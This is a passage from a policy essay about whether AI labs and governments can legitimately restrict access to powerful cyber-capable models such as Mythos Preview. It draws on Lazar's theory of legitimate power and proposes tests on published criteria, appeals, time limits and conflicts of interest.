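Caplan's view is most persuasive when people want the same outcome and disagree only about how to reach it, but access decisions often involve a choice between outcomes. Suppose that withholding a model prevents ten attacks on banks in one country but allows four attacks on hospitals in another, where defenders couldn't get the model. The developer may be the best judge of both numbers, but its engineers have no special knowledge of whether patients in the second country should bear that risk to protect savers in the first.

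Experts also disagree about policy even when they know much the same facts. About three weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI argued against limiting such models to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). *Political Authority and Expertise* argues more generally that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise.

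Obeying an expert may not solve the problem, even when the expertise is real. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority must make up for other people's unreliability without exposing them to very similar problems. A small firm that can't tell which flaws matter might do well to follow Anthropic's judgement, but it may be just as unable to tell when Anthropic is wrong or favouring its own products.

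People sensibly rely on experts they can't check. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, considers a patient who chooses an unexplained treatment that works over an explained one that works less well. Lazar thinks this is reasonable because trials can measure the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and the doctors' interests match theirs. Decisions to withhold a model meet these conditions poorly. Nobody can run a trial of the world with and without Mythos Preview, outsiders have struggled to check Anthropic's figures on repairs, and Anthropic sells its own security product.

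### Three questions about power

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. A good purpose answers only the first. To satisfy the second, the holder must act within limits, follow publicly known rules, treat people consistently and give them ways to challenge a decision. To satisfy the third, the holder must have a right to the power. For governing power, Lazar derives that right from democratic authorisation, which even a wise and kind dictator lacks.

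Lazar's demands are strict only when the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, which means setting and enforcing the rules by which an institution works. An AI company could object that it only sells a product, and an ordinary software company that turns away a customer does not govern in this sense. Anthropic came much closer to governing in April, when it chose who could search the world's most widely used software with the strongest tool available. This power shrank after rivals released similar models, so the demands on a developer should grow with the length and size of its lead.

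Customers also cannot make such a decision legitimate by accepting the terms of service. Lazar argues that consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative, and that nobody can consent on behalf of others who will bear the consequences. Willison, who is outside the programme, called the restriction of Mythos Preview "a reasonable trade-off" for people in his position. His opinion is some evidence that the decision was sensible, but he could not accept the trade-off on behalf of others, such as an Indian bank.

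Lazar concludes that people with governing power must be able to explain its use to the whole political community, as well as to those they refuse. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to issue fines for littering and keeps no record. None of them can prove the town appointed them, so a passer-by has no reason to obey. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out what the rules are, what evidence counts and who made the decision, but the explanation does not have to cover the inner workings of a model.

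Some of this information would help attackers. Lazar says elected representatives can hear it in a secure setting, as they do with military secrets. This works for a list of unrepaired flaws, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing partners, which would be of little use to attackers.

### Trying out two rules

Commentators on Project Glasswing have suggested rules that a lab could follow when it chooses who gets a model. These include serving credible defenders first and supporting democratic resilience, meaning the ability of democracies to withstand attacks and attempts to seize power. Both rules become controversial when a lab has to apply them.

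Two rival governments might each claim to have won a country's last election, with one controlling the capital and the national cybersecurity agency and the other controlling the north and its power stations. Engineers in the north would look like credible defenders, since an attack on their grid would cut power to hospitals. But they would answer to a government that could use the same model to break into ministries in the capital. If the lab supplied only one side, it would strengthen that side against the other. If it supplied both, each would be better able to attack as well as defend, and if it refused both, it would favour whichever already had the better hackers.

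Under a rule about democracy, the lab would still have to decide which claimant really won. Governments make such decisions when they recognise a foreign government, and their voters can punish them for it. The lab has one mostly technical option, which is to find flaws in software that both sides use and send the repairs to the software's makers, who can then protect everyone. That would not help with a control system that only one power station uses.

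Suppose the cybersecurity agency of a democratic ally has used the model for a year. The ally's government then postpones an election, replaces several judges and orders the agency to watch the opposition. The agency is still as good at protecting hospitals as before, so the rule about credible defenders gives no clear reason to cut it off. The rule about democracy does, but it doesn't specify when. If the lab cuts off access after the postponed election, it may expose hospitals to attack over what turns out to be a short delay, but if it waits for proof, the agency may already have used the model against the opposition.

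A lab could tie access to a published index of democracy. But such indexes usually appear once a year, and political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy. The lab would still have to choose the index and the cut-off, and decide how to respond if a powerful autocracy threatened a small ally for having access to a model that the autocracy was denied.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights say that companies should avoid contributing to human-rights abuses and check whether their activities do so. They give a lab a duty to consider these cases and a good reason to refuse an agency that is clearly helping to suppress an opposition, but not the right to settle a disputed election. Moving the decision to Washington would only partly help, since the ally's citizens can't vote there either. A foreign applicant would therefore need its own hearing, whoever made the decision.

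### Practical tests

These arguments suggest six tests for a decision to withhold a model or choose its users. A decision can pass some and fail others, and Lazar likewise treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

**Published criteria** should let an outsider predict most decisions. Anthropic partly achieved this in June with its standard for new Glasswing partners, but it did not explain how it would choose between two qualifying organisations or which countries it would exclude. Ordinary people could help set these criteria. Stanger describes how Taiwan's digital ministry used a text-message lottery in 2024 to choose 447 citizens, who met online to discuss fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Support for one popular proposal fell by 27.5 percentage points after the participants weighed its drawbacks, and the government used their conclusions in a law within months.

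The reasons given for a decision should connect it to a specific harm. In the document that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed its decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities", which is not itself a harm. Its other announcements connected those capabilities to cyberattacks. Individual applicants need reasons too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". A security firm that Anthropic turns away without explanation could make the same complaint.

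An appeal should go to someone the original decision-maker can't overrule or ignore. Stanger's example of a weak arrangement is the Oversight Board that Facebook created in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. The board received more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting it. An appeals panel for access to AI models would need a legal basis or a contract that the lab could not end at will.

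**A time limit** should end a restriction unless someone renews it with fresh reasons. In June, Anthropic forecast that rivals would have models like Mythos as early as December 2026, so a review of the restrictions on such models would be timely now. Without a time limit, waiting users have to prove that a restriction is out of date, usually with less information than the lab has.

**No self-exemption** means that the decision-maker follows the rule it applies to others or justifies the difference. As with Patel's argument, the justification depends on why the model is withheld. Vetting staff addresses the fear of misuse, but not the fear that nobody can control the model. Governments should meet this test too, particularly when an agency that limits others' access uses the model to attack foreign computers.

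The hardest condition to meet is **a decision-maker who does not profit from the decision**, because developers and governments both have an interest in who gets a model. A court, or a review body that the labs neither choose nor pay, would have less at stake. If no disinterested party is available, the decision-maker can at least disclose what it stands to gain and let someone else decide about its direct competitors.

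### When there is no time for procedure

A legitimate decision process takes time, and a lab with a dangerous model may have to act before the process is complete. A lab that discovers its new model can break into most of the world's computers should not release it just because no panel has met to review withholding it. Nor should the lab wait for a public consultation before warning the makers of the affected software. Even Just Security, which objected to relying on a company's goodwill, considered Anthropic's decision in April reasonable.

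Lazar's account allows for this reply. A sufficiently valuable goal can justify power that lacks proper authority, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve nearly as much. Even then, the people subject to that power have a legitimate complaint. Urgency therefore justifies the smallest step that deals with the danger. Keeping a model from the public for a few weeks is such a step, because the lab can reverse it, and so is warning the makers of vulnerable software. Using the model to build a stronger one is not, because the danger to software doesn't require it.

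When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it had a good reason to choose some defenders as partners quickly, and the largest software suppliers were an obvious place to start. That reason became weaker every week, because Anthropic did not need to finish the repair programme before publishing its selection criteria and setting up an appeal. It published its first report on the project's results after 45 days, and could have explained its choice of partners in the same period. Eight months after the launch, urgency no longer explains why refused applicants cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

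A reasonable schedule would require a lab to give its reasons to a public authority within days and to the public within a few weeks, with any secrets removed. After about 90 days, the restriction would need approval from someone other than the lab. The 90-day figure is a judgement, but it has some basis. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Governments should follow a similar schedule. The June directive lasted 18 days, which was long enough for officials to publish their evidence or show it to a court.

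Labs now produce new models every few months, so each model could bring a new emergency before the last one ends, and a lab could claim urgency indefinitely. But after the first emergency, a lab can expect more, so it can agree on criteria, reviewers and an appeals process before it trains the next model.

The 90 days might also end with no public body willing or able to decide. Automatic release would then be reckless if the model was still dangerous, because following the procedure would not protect the people at risk. The lab should keep the restriction, publish its reasons again and accept the most independent review it can get. It would still lack full authority, and the government's inaction would not justify giving up on a law that would replace the lab's own judgement.
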